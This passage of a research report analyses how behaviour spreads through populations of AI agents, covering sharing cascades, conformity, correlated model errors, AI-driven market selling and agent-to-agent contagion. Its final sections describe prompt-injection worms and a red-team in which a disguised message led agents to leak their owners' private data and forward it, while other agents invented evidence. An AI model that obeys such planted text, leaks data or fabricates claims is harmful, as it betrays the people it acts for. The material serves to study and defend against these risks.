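Suppose tests show that an agent also adopts the tool 20% of the time when only one of the three agents it looks at uses it. This adds 0.2 × 3x(1 − x)² to the next share and lowers the tipping point to about 29%. If the agent did so more than a third of the time, there would be no tipping point. Even a tiny share of users would grow, because an average of three agents look at each user, and each user would on average lead more than one of them to adopt the tool.

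All of this follows from asking one agent what it does when none, one, two or three others use the tool.

### A test with 1,000 agents

Baumann and Starnini checked whether this approach works for language-model agents on a network. Their 1,000 agents ran on Mistral 7B, a small open model. In the prompt, they described each agent as a social media user trying to maximise engagement, showed it a post, and told it that m of the k peers it followed supported the post. The agent then answered yes or no to sharing it. The four posts were "Migration must be limited", "Migration must be stopped", "The police should be defunded" and "Everybody should have the right to own a gun".

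The researchers used three networks. Two were random, with an average of two contacts per agent in one and five in the other. In the third, most agents had three to five contacts, but a few hubs had far more, up to 155. At the start, a randomly chosen fraction of agents, called seeds, shared the post. The other agents decided whether to share it each time more of their contacts did, and they could not undo a decision to share.

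Baumann and Starnini measured f(m,k), the chance that an agent shares a post when m of its k contacts have shared it. They queried the model 200 times for each combination of m and k, which took about two million queries per post.

Whether an agent shared a post depended on both how many of its contacts had shared it and how many contacts it had. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. An agent with 20 contacts needed about six or seven sharers to reach an even chance of sharing, while one with 152 contacts needed about 12 to 18. People may differ. Baumann and Starnini cite *Local cascades induced global contagion*, a study of Skype users whose thresholds, measured as fractions, did not appear to depend on how many contacts they had.

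The posts differed most for agents with few contacts. When one of three contacts had shared the gun post, an agent shared it 82% of the time, compared with at most 23% for the other posts. As a result, the gun post had an R of 0.79 on the sparsest network, while the others had between 0.03 and 0.33. The gun post did not quite meet Watts's condition, but starting with about 16 agents was enough for it to reach 73% of the network.

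### From one agent's answers to a forecast

An agent has another chance to share each time one more of its contacts does. The chance that it has shared by the time m contacts have is therefore

F(m,k) = 1 − [1 − f(1,k)] × [1 − f(2,k)] × … × [1 − f(m,k)].

If an agent has a 10% chance of sharing when one contact has shared, 20% when two have and 30% when three have, the chance that it shares at one of these stages is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%.

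The mean-field calculation then looks for q, the chance that a link leads to an agent that has shared. If s is the share of seeds,

q = s + (1 − s) × (average of F over the agents that links lead to).

The average depends on q, because q determines how many sharing contacts an agent is likely to have. Starting from q = 0 and substituting repeatedly gives the value of q. Near the tipping point, a slight increase in s can raise q from a low value to a high one.

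The table gives the tipping points this method predicts, meaning the smallest share of seeds from which a post reaches half the agents.

| Post | Random, 2 contacts on average | Random, 5 contacts on average | Network with hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migration must be limited | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| Migration must be stopped | Above 30%, if any | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| The police should be defunded | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
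| Right to own a gun | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

In the full simulations, where the language model made every decision, the tipping points ranged from 5.9% to 20.6% on the denser random network and from 5.6% to 14.7% on the network with hubs. The predictions were very close on the random network and slightly too low on the network with hubs.

### Why a rule based on the fraction fails

A simpler method is to average the agents' responses and assume that they all react to the fraction of contacts in the same way. Baumann and Starnini tried this, and the forecasts were badly wrong. On the network with hubs, the method predicted that every post would take off from a start of 1% or less.

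The error came from giving too much weight to well-connected agents. The average counted each number of contacts once, regardless of how many agents had it, so the 11% of agents with ten or more contacts received 94% of the weight. These agents need a smaller fraction of their contacts to share before they are persuaded, so the average made the population look easier to persuade than it was.

On the sparsest network, averaging led to the opposite mistake for the gun post. The averaged chance of sharing when a third of contacts had shared was 45%, but the measured chance when one of three contacts had shared was 82%, so the prediction missed a large cascade.

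Weighting the average by how many agents have each number of contacts reduced the typical error from 14% of the population to 9%, but made some forecasts worse. Testing an agent only in a large group did not work either. If every agent responded to the fraction of its contacts sharing a post as an agent with 155 contacts did, every post would take off everywhere after starting with 0.5% of the population, but if they responded to the number of contacts as that agent did, almost nothing would spread.

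### What the test leaves out

Baumann and Starnini say they expected the full response to predict the population's behaviour, because their agents had nothing else to react to. Each agent received only the post and the two numbers, and kept no memory of its earlier decisions. The experiment is strong evidence that testers must vary the number of contacts, but it provides little evidence that more complicated agents are predictable.

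The study also used one small model, one prompt, four posts and artificial networks with few closed circles of friends. The researchers did not test whether rewording the gun post would change its unusual result. Even in this simple setting, the police post spread slightly earlier than predicted.

Forecasts are least reliable near a tipping point, where they matter most. An error in the measured response changes how many agents share, which changes how many others share, and so on. If each extra sharer leads to an average of 0.95 more, the error grows twentyfold. A tester can reduce the error with more queries, but the test already needs many, since the number of combinations to test grows with the square of the largest number of contacts.

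### Following the majority in larger groups

Agents may also have to agree on something, and can change their choices in the process. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied groups choosing between two meaningless labels in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; later version in Science Advances, 2026). At each step, one agent saw a list of all the others' current choices and made its own. The agents had no memory and no reward for agreeing.

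Let d be the share of agents choosing the first label minus the share choosing the second. The researchers found that, for most models, the chance of choosing the first label closely followed

chance = ½ × [1 + tanh(βd)],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which they call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. At β = 0, the agent chooses at random. At β = 2, it chooses the first label 69% of the time when 60% of the others have, and 98% of the time when all of them have.

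The mean-field forecast comes from repeatedly replacing the lead, d, with tanh(βd). At β = 0.8, a lead of 0.5 shrinks to 0.38, 0.30 and 0.23, and eventually disappears. At β = 1.5, a lead of 0.1 grows to 0.15, 0.22 and 0.32, and settles at 0.86, a split of 93% to 7%. The boundary between these outcomes is β = 1.

Complete agreement requires a stronger majority force, especially in a large group. At β = 2, an agent still disagrees with an otherwise unanimous group about 1.8% of the time. A group of 50 would therefore have about one dissenter on average and would sometimes agree completely. A group of 1,000 would have about 18. The researchers calculate that a group can reach agreement quickly only if β is above about half the natural logarithm of its size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

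For most models, β also fell as the group grew, which made agreement even harder. The largest group that could readily agree was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the required value at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. The GPT-4 Turbo figure is less certain because the researchers ran only one full simulation at that size.

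They compare these limits with the 150 to 300 people in a typical informal human group. The comparison is loose because that figure describes how many relationships people can maintain, not how many people can agree on a label. In AlphaGalileo's summary of the published study, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, De Marzo says all the models followed the same law. In the earlier version of the study, however, GPT-3.5 Turbo did not fit the law well and sometimes went against a small majority.

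More capable models followed the majority more closely in this experiment, whereas Hashemi and colleagues found that more capable models were less swayed by the popularity of songs. Agents could judge the songs by their lyrics, but they had no basis for judging the labels except the choices of other agents. A model's response to the majority on one task may therefore not reliably predict its response on another.

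### Predicting when a group gets stuck

In a follow-up, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) gave agents real opinions to choose between. They added a number h for how much a model favours one side, so the lead d becomes tanh(β(d + h)) at each step.

Suppose β = 2 and 95% of a group start on the side that the model disfavours, which is a lead of −0.9. If h is 0.1, the lead settles at −0.93 and the group stays on that side. If h is 0.4, the lead moves through −0.76, −0.62, −0.41 and −0.02 to 0.64, and the group switches sides. In theory, a group with this β and starting lead switches only if h is above about 0.27.

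The researchers tested the boundary on nine models, using 20 pairs of opinions for each model and running ten simulations per pair from this lopsided start. The boundary correctly separated the pairs where groups stayed stuck from the pairs where they switched back. For example, groups of 50 agents running on Gemma 3 27B always returned to supporting renewable energy over fossil fuels, no matter how few supported it at first.

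The paper concludes that testing individual agents cannot guarantee how a group will behave. This is true of tests that ask each agent for its opinion in private. But it also predicted the group's outcome from the choices of single agents that saw what others supported, so testing one agent can reveal the problem if the test includes that information.

Populations also need to be tested at different sizes. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that interaction can strengthen a model's biases, create new ones or reverse its preferences, and that these effects do not change in proportion to the number of agents. A trial with ten agents may therefore be a poor predictor of how a thousand will behave.

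### How large do cascades get in working teams?

Choosing a label or sharing a post is much simpler than the work companies give to agents. Venkatesh and Cui studied coding and planning teams, whose tasks were closer to that work. They measured how large cascades became in about 98,000 runs, most of them using GPT-4o-mini, but did not try to predict cascade size from tests on one agent.

| Measure | What it counts | Largest value |
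|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Events in a tree of sub-tasks | 118 |
| Revision | Steps in a chain of revisions to a claim | 74 |
| Contradiction | Agents disputing the same claim | 83 |
| Merging | Claims combined in a single step | 33 |
| Total effort | All later events linked to one original claim | 1,320 |

They report that all five measures follow a truncated power law. In a power law, an event becomes rarer by a fixed factor each time its size doubles. For total effort, the fitted exponent is 2.22, so a cascade becomes about 4.7 times rarer each time its total effort doubles. The power law is "truncated" because limits such as the agents' time and memory make the largest events even rarer.

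Cascade sizes are clearly very unequal, but the evidence that they follow a power law is much weaker. A power law would let developers use small cascades to estimate the risk of huge ones. However, the fit for total effort starts at 8 events, and the truncation takes over at around 57, so the power law covers less than a tenfold range. The fitted curve would almost never produce a cascade of more than 1,000 events, yet the largest had 1,320. The curve therefore fails for the largest cascades, which a safety team would most want to predict.

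Venkatesh and Cui show that a truncated power law fits better than the alternatives they tried, but not that it fits well. They report the distance between the data and the curve but not the probability of a gap that large arising by chance. Some of the numbers also need explaining. One table reports 411,300 measurements of total effort, while another reports about 170,000. The exponents for 16 combinations of measure and task all change by exactly the same amounts from one network to the next, which would be surprising if they had estimated each exponent separately from noisy data.

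Agents merging their work made up 19% of events in a typical cascade but only 8% in the largest 1%, where agents mostly created sub-tasks and disputed one another's claims. This finding does not depend on the power law and may be more useful. When the researchers made agents combine their work once it became too fragmented, task success rose by 2% to 12%, with the largest gains on planning tasks in densely connected teams.

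### Memory, tools and open-ended messages

Memory makes an agent's decisions depend on one another. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of sharing a post at each of three exposures. If the decisions are independent, it has a 66% chance of sharing the post at least once. If it remembers its first decision and always repeats it, the chance stays at 30%. A test that uses a fresh copy of the agent for each exposure would not show the difference.

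Testing an agent with every possible memory quickly becomes impractical as the number of choices grows. The agents in the naming game of Ashery and colleagues remembered five rounds. With two letters to choose from, each round had four possible outcomes, so there were 4⁵, or 1,024, possible memories. With ten letters, there are ten billion. Testers would have to find the few features of a memory that matter, such as how often each letter had worked.

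Tools create another difficulty for prediction, because agents can use them to change who affects whom. Baumann and Starnini's forecast assumes a fixed network, but an agent with access to a shared file or website can reach agents it isn't connected to in that network. In the July 2026 attack, OpenAI's agents built their own message board, so a forecast based on the connections OpenAI intended would have missed the most important ones.

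With open-ended messages, agents can also learn why others support a plan, not just how many do. An agent that ignores ten supporters may change its mind when one of them gives a convincing reason, and testers cannot list every reason in advance. Baumann and Starnini cite evidence that the arguments in a message can sway an agent more than the identity of its sender.

They suggest adding these features one at a time, for example by measuring a separate response for each type of agent and then for different histories. After each step, researchers would compare the forecast with a full simulation to measure how much it still missed. Developers would still have to run whole groups of agents, but they could use the forecasts, which take less compute, to search thousands of possible networks and run full simulations only for those that looked close to a tipping point.

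## Does running many copies of the same model make them fail together?

The forecasts for networks all concern agents that react to one another, but agents that never exchange a message can also fail at the same time because they run on the same model, read the same news or follow the same rule. Copies of one model tend to make the same choices and mistakes, and models from different companies share more mistakes than expected by chance. The harm this does depends on what else the agents have in common.

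### Telling a shared cause from a spreading fault

Operators can often tell a shared fault from one that spread between agents by isolating the agents. Suppose 60 of 200 agents that handle insurance claims start rejecting valid ones. The operator restores all 200 from copies saved the day before, cuts the links between them and gives them the same claims again. If about 60 fail again, the cause is something they share. If only one or two fail, the fault probably spread from them to the others.

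Timing is a weaker clue. Contagion usually starts with a few agents and speeds up, whereas a shared cause can affect all the agents at once. But a faulty update that reaches a few agents every hour will look like contagion even if the agents never interact.

### How many independent agents is a group worth?

Suppose n agents each estimate the value of the same house, and the error in each estimate has variance s². Let r be the correlation between any two agents' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The error in the group's average estimate then has variance

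s² × [r + (1 − r)/n].

The formula comes from squaring the sum of the agents' errors. The expanded square contains n squared errors, each averaging s², and n(n − 1) products of two different agents' errors, each averaging rs². Dividing the total by n² gives the result.

As the group grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero, but r stays the same. At r = 0.3, the average of 10 agents has 37% of the variance of a single agent, the average of 100 has 30.7%, and the average of a million has 30%. The average of n independent agents would have 1/n of the variance, so a hundred agents at r = 0.3 reduce the variance about as much as three independent ones, and adding 999,900 more barely reduces it further. Even at r = 0.01, a hundred agents are equivalent to only about 50 independent ones.

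Two populations with the same correlation between agents' failures can have very different worst days. Suppose each population has 100 agents, and each agent has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. In the first population, a shared input determines whether all the agents fail or all of them work on 30% of days, and they fail independently on the rest. All 100 then fail together about once a year. In the second, each agent has a 31% chance of failing on about 12 days a year, so about 31 fail on each of those days, and no agents fail on other days. The correlation is 0.3 in both populations, but all 100 agents in the second will almost certainly never fail on the same day.

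Nagaraj and Lee express the cost of correlation as the capital a company would need to cover all but the worst 1% of outcomes. In their illustrative figures, the company needs $2,245 for a single agent, $153 per agent for 256 independent agents, and $782 per agent for 256 agents that share one base model.

### Why everyone may choose the same model anyway

Companies could avoid this problem by choosing different models, but each may have a good reason not to. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied two firms, each hiring one person. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or use a more accurate algorithm, which gives both firms the same ranking if they both use it. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

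Suppose one of three candidates is far better than the other two. A firm's staff rank the best candidate first 70% of the time, second 15% and third 15%. The algorithm ranks the best candidate first 80% of the time, second 10% and third 10%. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the best candidate.

| The firm uses | The other firm uses its staff | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
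| Its staff | 46.6% | 42.8% |
| The algorithm | 52.8% | 45.0% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both switch from staff to the algorithm, their chances fall from 46.6% to 45%. When both rely on staff and the first firm to pick overlooks the best candidate, the second firm judges the candidates afresh and will probably notice the mistake. When both use the algorithm, the second firm sees the same flawed list.

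Here monoculture does harm even though the algorithm works as intended throughout, unlike in the common comparison to a field planted with a single crop, which does well until a disease arrives. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly natural conditions on how rankings go wrong, there is always some algorithm more accurate than the staff that produces this trap. Not every more accurate algorithm does so, and in the example, one that ranked the best candidate first 90% of the time and second 5% would leave both firms better off.

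The loss may also be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the most that a related hiring market can lose when firms follow common advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. These models also leave out people's main worry about AI agents, that a shared mistake can change the environment all the agents then react to.

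### How often do different models make the same mistake?

A mix of models protects a population only if the models fail on different occasions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. The Hugging Face collection covered 349 models, and the one from Stanford's Helm project covered 71. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

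When two models both got a question wrong on Helm, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face data, the figures were 42% and 13%. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

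More accurate models shared more of their mistakes. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on about 13 percentage points more of their errors. Sharing a developer added about 2 points. On the Hugging Face data, higher accuracy added about 5 points and sharing a developer about 7. Buying a model from a second company therefore helps somewhat, but less if both companies' models are very capable.

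Some of this agreement may have little to do with how companies build their models. A tempting wrong option can mislead both careful people and models, even if they work independently. Occasionally the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models had apparently got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models had picked the same answer and the test turned out to be flawed, so the agreement was a sign that the models were right.

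For a company that relies on several models to check one another, how often the models really make the same mistake matters more than why. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote couldn't identify which one. If the 15 models had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time even if each model were right only 75% of the time.

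Kim and colleagues found a similar weakness when one model grades another's answers. The grader tends to accept wrong answers that it would also have given, so it overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer. An agent that checks another agent's work may miss mistakes for the same reason.

They also simulated hiring with real CVs, with each firm interviewing the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. When each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. The comparison overstates the harm, because all the firms used the same job description and some applicants were presumably unsuitable for it.

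### Are more capable models more alike?

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern in trading decisions. The researchers gave seven models 64 market scenarios that varied recent price trends, volatility, analysts' opinions and the gap between an asset's price and its true value. They then removed the part of each model's trades that this gap explained, and measured how closely the remainders matched across models.

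Pairs of more capable models matched more closely. Averaging any number of models could not reduce the variance of the remainders below about half that of a single model. Models from the same company were not significantly more alike than models from different companies, but with only 21 pairs, the test could easily have missed an effect as small as those Kim and colleagues found.

The matching remainders were not necessarily errors. Several models may all be responding sensibly if they buy a little more of an asset that analysts recommend.

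Ross and colleagues then simulated a market with a single asset, in which AI agents running on one model traded alongside traders that bought and sold at random. The more AI agents there were, the more closely the price followed the asset's true value. The agents' similar behaviour steadied the market because they acted on accurate information.

The result reversed when every agent received eight comments each round claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were AI agents, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as when all were random traders. The comments told agents to trade on the lower estimate, so this partly tested whether they would follow bad instructions. Ross and colleagues did not mix models within a market, so the experiment cannot show how much a mixture would have helped.

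### What Anthropic saw when copies worked together

Anthropic describes its agents as "low variance", meaning that they often act alike where people would do many different things. In an early version of its game-building experiment, 30 agents running on the same model started at the same moment, and 18 created a branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) called "mvp-game-loop". Agents in a writing workshop could choose any subject, yet in several runs more than one called its first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to build something impressive, over half the agents chose one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects also ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another.

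The consequences were worse when agents competed. In one experiment, agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if they cooperate. The agents could talk to one another, and they all adopted the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which ruined their scores. In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

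The branch names are the clearest case of a shared cause, because agents that start at the same moment have little chance to copy one another. The agents in the prisoner's dilemma could talk, so a strategy may have spread among them. The job queue problem probably started with the agents' similarity and grew worse through a feedback loop, since competing agents have more reason to keep asking when others are crowding them out.

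Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all run on its Claude models. It still expects many agents facing the same situation to act much more alike than people would. The experiments do not show how much more alike they would be, because Anthropic reports no comparison groups of people or of agents running on a mix of models.

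### A model of AI-managed wealth

Finance is a good test case because agents there react to shared prices and the cost of acting together is easy to measure. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, built a model in which AI agents manage the savings of many clients. The agents can hold cash and 20 large American stocks, whose returns are simulated using stretches of real data from 1990 to 2022. The agents are simple rules, not language models, but Kohli based the similarity of their opinions on measurements of real language models.

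Each agent predicts which stocks will do well, but usually acts on a new prediction only after its client starts a conversation. Clients do this more often after large market moves. Every agent also runs a daily risk check. Half of the agents have a rule to hold less stock when the market becomes volatile, and 30% have one to halve their holdings after a 15% loss from the peak. The agents' trades move prices, and the next day's risk checks use the new prices.

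Kohli assumes that 60% of the variation in an agent's views comes from its AI model and 40% from its client's circumstances. About half of the model's part (48%) is common to all AI models. The views of two agents therefore have a correlation of 0.6 if they use the same model, and 0.6 × 0.48, or 0.29, if they use different ones. In September 2026, one chatbot had 80.5% of worldwide use, so two randomly chosen clients would use the same one about 66% of the time. The average correlation is then

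0.66 × 0.6 + 0.34 × 0.29 = 0.49.

By the earlier formula, a very large group with this correlation is equivalent to 1/0.49, or about two, independent investors. Spreading clients evenly over a very large number of providers would lower the correlation only to 0.29, which is equivalent to about 3.5 independent investors. Changing the market shares cannot lower the risk further, because the outputs of different providers' models still partly agree.

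### The multiplier from simultaneous selling

A risk check can turn a fall in prices into more selling. Suppose each fall leads agents to sell enough to cause a further fall k times as large. If k is below 1, a first fall of 2% leads to a total fall of 2%/(1 − k), by the same sum as for the branching number. The total is 4% at k = 0.5 and 10% at k = 0.8. If k is 1 or more, the total fall has no limit.

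This kind of runaway fall does not occur in Kohli's full simulation. Prices respond to roughly the square root of the amount sold, so selling four times as much only doubles the fall. In a harsher version, prices fall in proportion to sales, all agents follow the risk rules, and they hold 20% of the market. Even then, the estimated k reaches only 0.06, which makes a fall about 6% larger. Most of the damage comes from many agents selling at once rather than from long chains of selling.

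Kohli mainly measures how far the agents' own trades push the whole market down in the worst 1% of five-day periods. This fall is at least 0.62% when agents manage 1% of the market, and it is 1.41% when they manage 5% and 2.16% when they manage 15%. These falls are about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as with an older kind of automated adviser that uses the same views but checks each client's account once a month.

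Kohli replayed real market declines with agents managing 10% of the market. The stocks fell by 39.7% in the real 2020 crash, and the agents deepened that fall by almost nine percentage points. In the 2008 replay, the agents also caused sharp falls, but the lowest point was about 1.5 percentage points higher than without them because they sold early and bought again before the bottom. This kind of selling seems most dangerous in a fast crash.

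### Does it matter that the agents share a model?

Kohli found that these market-wide falls did not grow when more agents used the same AI model. Among agents with strong views, the falls were smaller with a single provider (1.44%) than with fully independent views (2.05%). An agent that likes one stock usually sells another to pay for it. If thousands of agents share that opinion, they move the prices of those two stocks sharply but hardly affect the market as a whole. The market falls when the risk rules make agents sell everything at once, and agents follow these rules whatever their opinions.

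Kohli concludes that shared models cause crowding in individual stocks instead. The simulations only modestly support this. Stronger views increased crowding, and basing more of each agent's view on its client reduced one measure of crowding by 15%. But spreading agents with strong views over more providers reduced that measure by only about 5%, because the providers' models partly agreed.

Concentration mattered much more when a provider's model was wrong. Kohli made agents falsely pessimistic for five days, as might happen if an attacker tampered with a data source. The market fell by up to 1.05% when this error affected the provider that served 80% of agents, but by 0.19% when it affected one of ten equal providers. When the error affected all providers, the market fell by 1.2% to 1.3%, however the agents were divided among them.

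So model concentration can contribute to a market-wide fall if the shared mistake concerns the whole market. This also helps reconcile Kohli's results with those of Ross and colleagues, whose market had only one asset, so agents that sold it had no other asset to buy.

Real investors might buy what the agents sell, or sell ahead of them and make the fall worse. The simulation includes neither reaction. It also leaves out bonds and smaller companies, whose prices may be easier to move.

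### Varying the rules instead of the models

Kohli tested several remedies with agents managing 5% of the market. The table shows how much each changed the worst market-wide falls.

| Change | Effect on the worst falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | About 0% |
| Views based mostly on each client's circumstances | +6% |
| Large amounts of random noise in agents' views | +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
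| A cap on agents' daily trading when it becomes heavy | −35% |
| Different risk thresholds for different agents | −52% |
| Slower trades, the cap and varied thresholds together | −63% |

The noise made agents trade about ten times as much, which cost their clients money. The combination in the last row had no measurable cost to clients. With slower trades and varied thresholds, the cap took effect on only 0.7% of days.

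The best remedy depended on the rule that made agents sell. When they sold because the market was volatile, varying the thresholds worked best, because agents no longer all reacted to the same signal in the same way. When they sold because of losses, slower trading worked best, because each sale added less to the losses that would trigger the next. To choose a remedy, a regulator would need to know which rules agents follow across the whole market, which no single firm can see. Kohli proposes that firms pool encrypted totals of their trades, so that a regulator could see how much agents are buying or selling overall without seeing any client's account.

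These results give reason to doubt that having more AI companies would by itself make markets much safer. They are weaker evidence of exactly how much varied rules would help, because real agents may not follow a fixed rule, and language models could change one another's thresholds by sharing news and opinions.

### What central banks think

Regulators take the risk seriously but see little sign that agents already control enough money to cause it. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told British MPs in October 2025 that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, though it was watching for herding (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026, Hall was warning that trading agents, once they trade more, could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski,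 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) says recent incidents showed how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them, and that common technologies and providers are linking financial firms more closely. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank's Financial Policy Committee thinks agents could speed up withdrawals of deposits and investments, even if each agent works as intended. It considers the use of agents in the most important financial functions still limited.

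In an October survey by the Bank and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, 80% of the firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% let agents take actions within set limits, 22% gave them conditional autonomy, and only 2% gave them broad autonomy. These are shares of firms, not of the money that agents manage, so they cannot be compared directly with the market shares in Kohli's model.

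Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in a June 2026 speech that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but warned that this could change quickly. The speech is on the Bank for International Settlements website. In April, she had said that the Bank of England's tests would focus on herding that could worsen sell-offs, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

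In Project Logos, the BIS is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to simulate a market where language-model agents, rather than simple rules, manage portfolios (BIS, 2026). A poster for the work, BIS's *Project Logos*, lists plans to compare these agents with rule-based ones and find out what makes them act alike. The results could test Kohli's claim that the risk rules matter more than the choice of model.

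The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has issued 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly. The areas that Business Quarter says they cover, such as management oversight, testing and handling incidents, are mostly matters for individual firms. A firm could do well in all of them and its agents could still sell at the same time as other firms' agents.

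### When variety protects

Using different models protects best against faults specific to one model. If a company runs half of its agents on a second provider's model, that half should keep working when the first provider is attacked or releases a bad update. The same applies to the sudden turn that Anderson describes, if the text that triggers it affects only one model.

A company that runs its agents on two models gains little from the second if the same false report misleads both or both make the same mistake. It also gains little if all its agents sell when their losses reach the same level, or retry a failed request at the same second. Varying the loss thresholds and staggering the retries protects better against these synchronized actions, even if every agent runs on the same model. These measures would not help if the agents all made the same wrong decision at different times.

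Variety can also make a group worse. Adding weaker models to a vote can lower its accuracy, as the Colombian law test showed, and similar agents can be useful when they act on good information. Before paying for a second model, a company could test both models on its own past failures and near misses and count how many both get wrong. If the second model fails on almost all the cases the first gets wrong, adding it gives the company little extra protection.

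## Do harmful instructions and ideas spread from agent to agent?

Agents that share a model can fail together without interacting. Agents can also spread a fault when one reads a harmful instruction, acts on it and writes it where another will read it.

A language model receives instructions in the same form as the material it reads, so an agent summarising an email may mistake a sentence in the email for an instruction. If the instruction is to pass the text on, the agent may copy it into a reply, a shared file or a web page. This can happen without an ordinary software bug, because reading and writing are the agent's job.

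Since 2024, several teams have made text spread from agent to agent in experiments. On the one public network that researchers have studied closely, nearly all the attempts they found stopped after a single step.

### How many contacts does a contagion need?

The branching number R has three parts:

R = contacts per day × chance of uptake per contact × days the agent stays affected.

Suppose an affected agent writes to three others a day, one in four of them takes up the instruction, and each affected agent keeps it for four days. R, the average number of agents to which each affected agent passes the instruction, is then 3 × 0.25 × 4 = 3. If the operator wipes every agent's memory each night, agents keep the instruction for only one day and R falls to 0.75. An outbreak that starts with one agent then reaches an average of four, including the first.

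Immunity works on the middle factor. If a share v of the agents never takes up the instruction, R falls to R × (1 − v), which is below 1 when

v > 1 − 1/R.

At R = 2, half the population must be immune to keep an outbreak from growing. That share rises to two-thirds at R = 3 and 90% at R = 10. The remaining agents need no protection, because an outbreak among them reaches immune agents too often to keep going.

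More agents need a precaution if it is only partly effective. Suppose it blocks 80% of the transmissions to any agent that has it. At R = 2, about 63% of agents need it instead of half. At R = 10, giving it to every agent only lowers R to 2. The formula assumes that immune agents are scattered at random. If one company protects all its agents and its suppliers protect none, the contagion can still spread among the suppliers.

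### From self-copying emails to live agents

The early demonstrations came in 2024. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built Morris II, named after a 1988 computer worm, which used a message that AI email assistants copied into their own replies. In Agent Smith, Gu and colleagues simulated up to a million agents that could read images, and spread a single doctored image among them. In Prompt Infection, Lee and Tiwari similarly spread text instructions among cooperating agents.

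Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind Viruses* that these attacks relied on shared memory that stored incoming text and images unchanged. The system copied the content automatically, so nobody had to persuade an agent to do it. In later experiments, the spread depended more on the agents' own choices.

In Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026), researchers attacked an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, had been posting, trading and messaging for weeks. They sent one agent a message disguised as a game. Each agent that received it handed over private data about its owner, picked another agent and forwarded the message. The message reached all six agents in the test group, returned to the first and kept circulating for over 12 minutes, until the agents hit limits on how many actions they could take.

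Each agent chose one new target at a time, so the message spread in a single chain rather than branching out. The chain lasted because agents would act on the message again when it came back.

False claims also spread on the platform. The researchers got one agent to post that another was behaving suspiciously, and nudged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of these agents invented evidence. One agent that called the thread a witch hunt received more downvotes than upvotes. However, a small fraction of agents had adopted security habits, which limited how far the attacks spread.

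### An idea loose in a coding team

Papadopoulos and colleagues ran the most complete study so far of text that spreads by persuasion. They call an idea or goal a "mind virus" if the agents that adopt it act in ways that pass it on. A mind virus may also change those agents' behaviour in other ways, as a disease causes symptoms.

In the first setting, six agents shared a programming project. Five took tasks from a common queue, worked on the same files and could message one another. The sixth carried the virus in its system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model, and could only send messages. At the end of the session, the five had a last chance to write in their memory files. An agent counted as infected only if another model judged that its file clearly advocated the idea.

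Two of the ideas, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, were harmless. The other two were AI supremacy over people and one country's dominance of the world. The researchers had a language model, Kimi K2.5, repeatedly rewrite the infecting prompts, and kept the versions that spread best.

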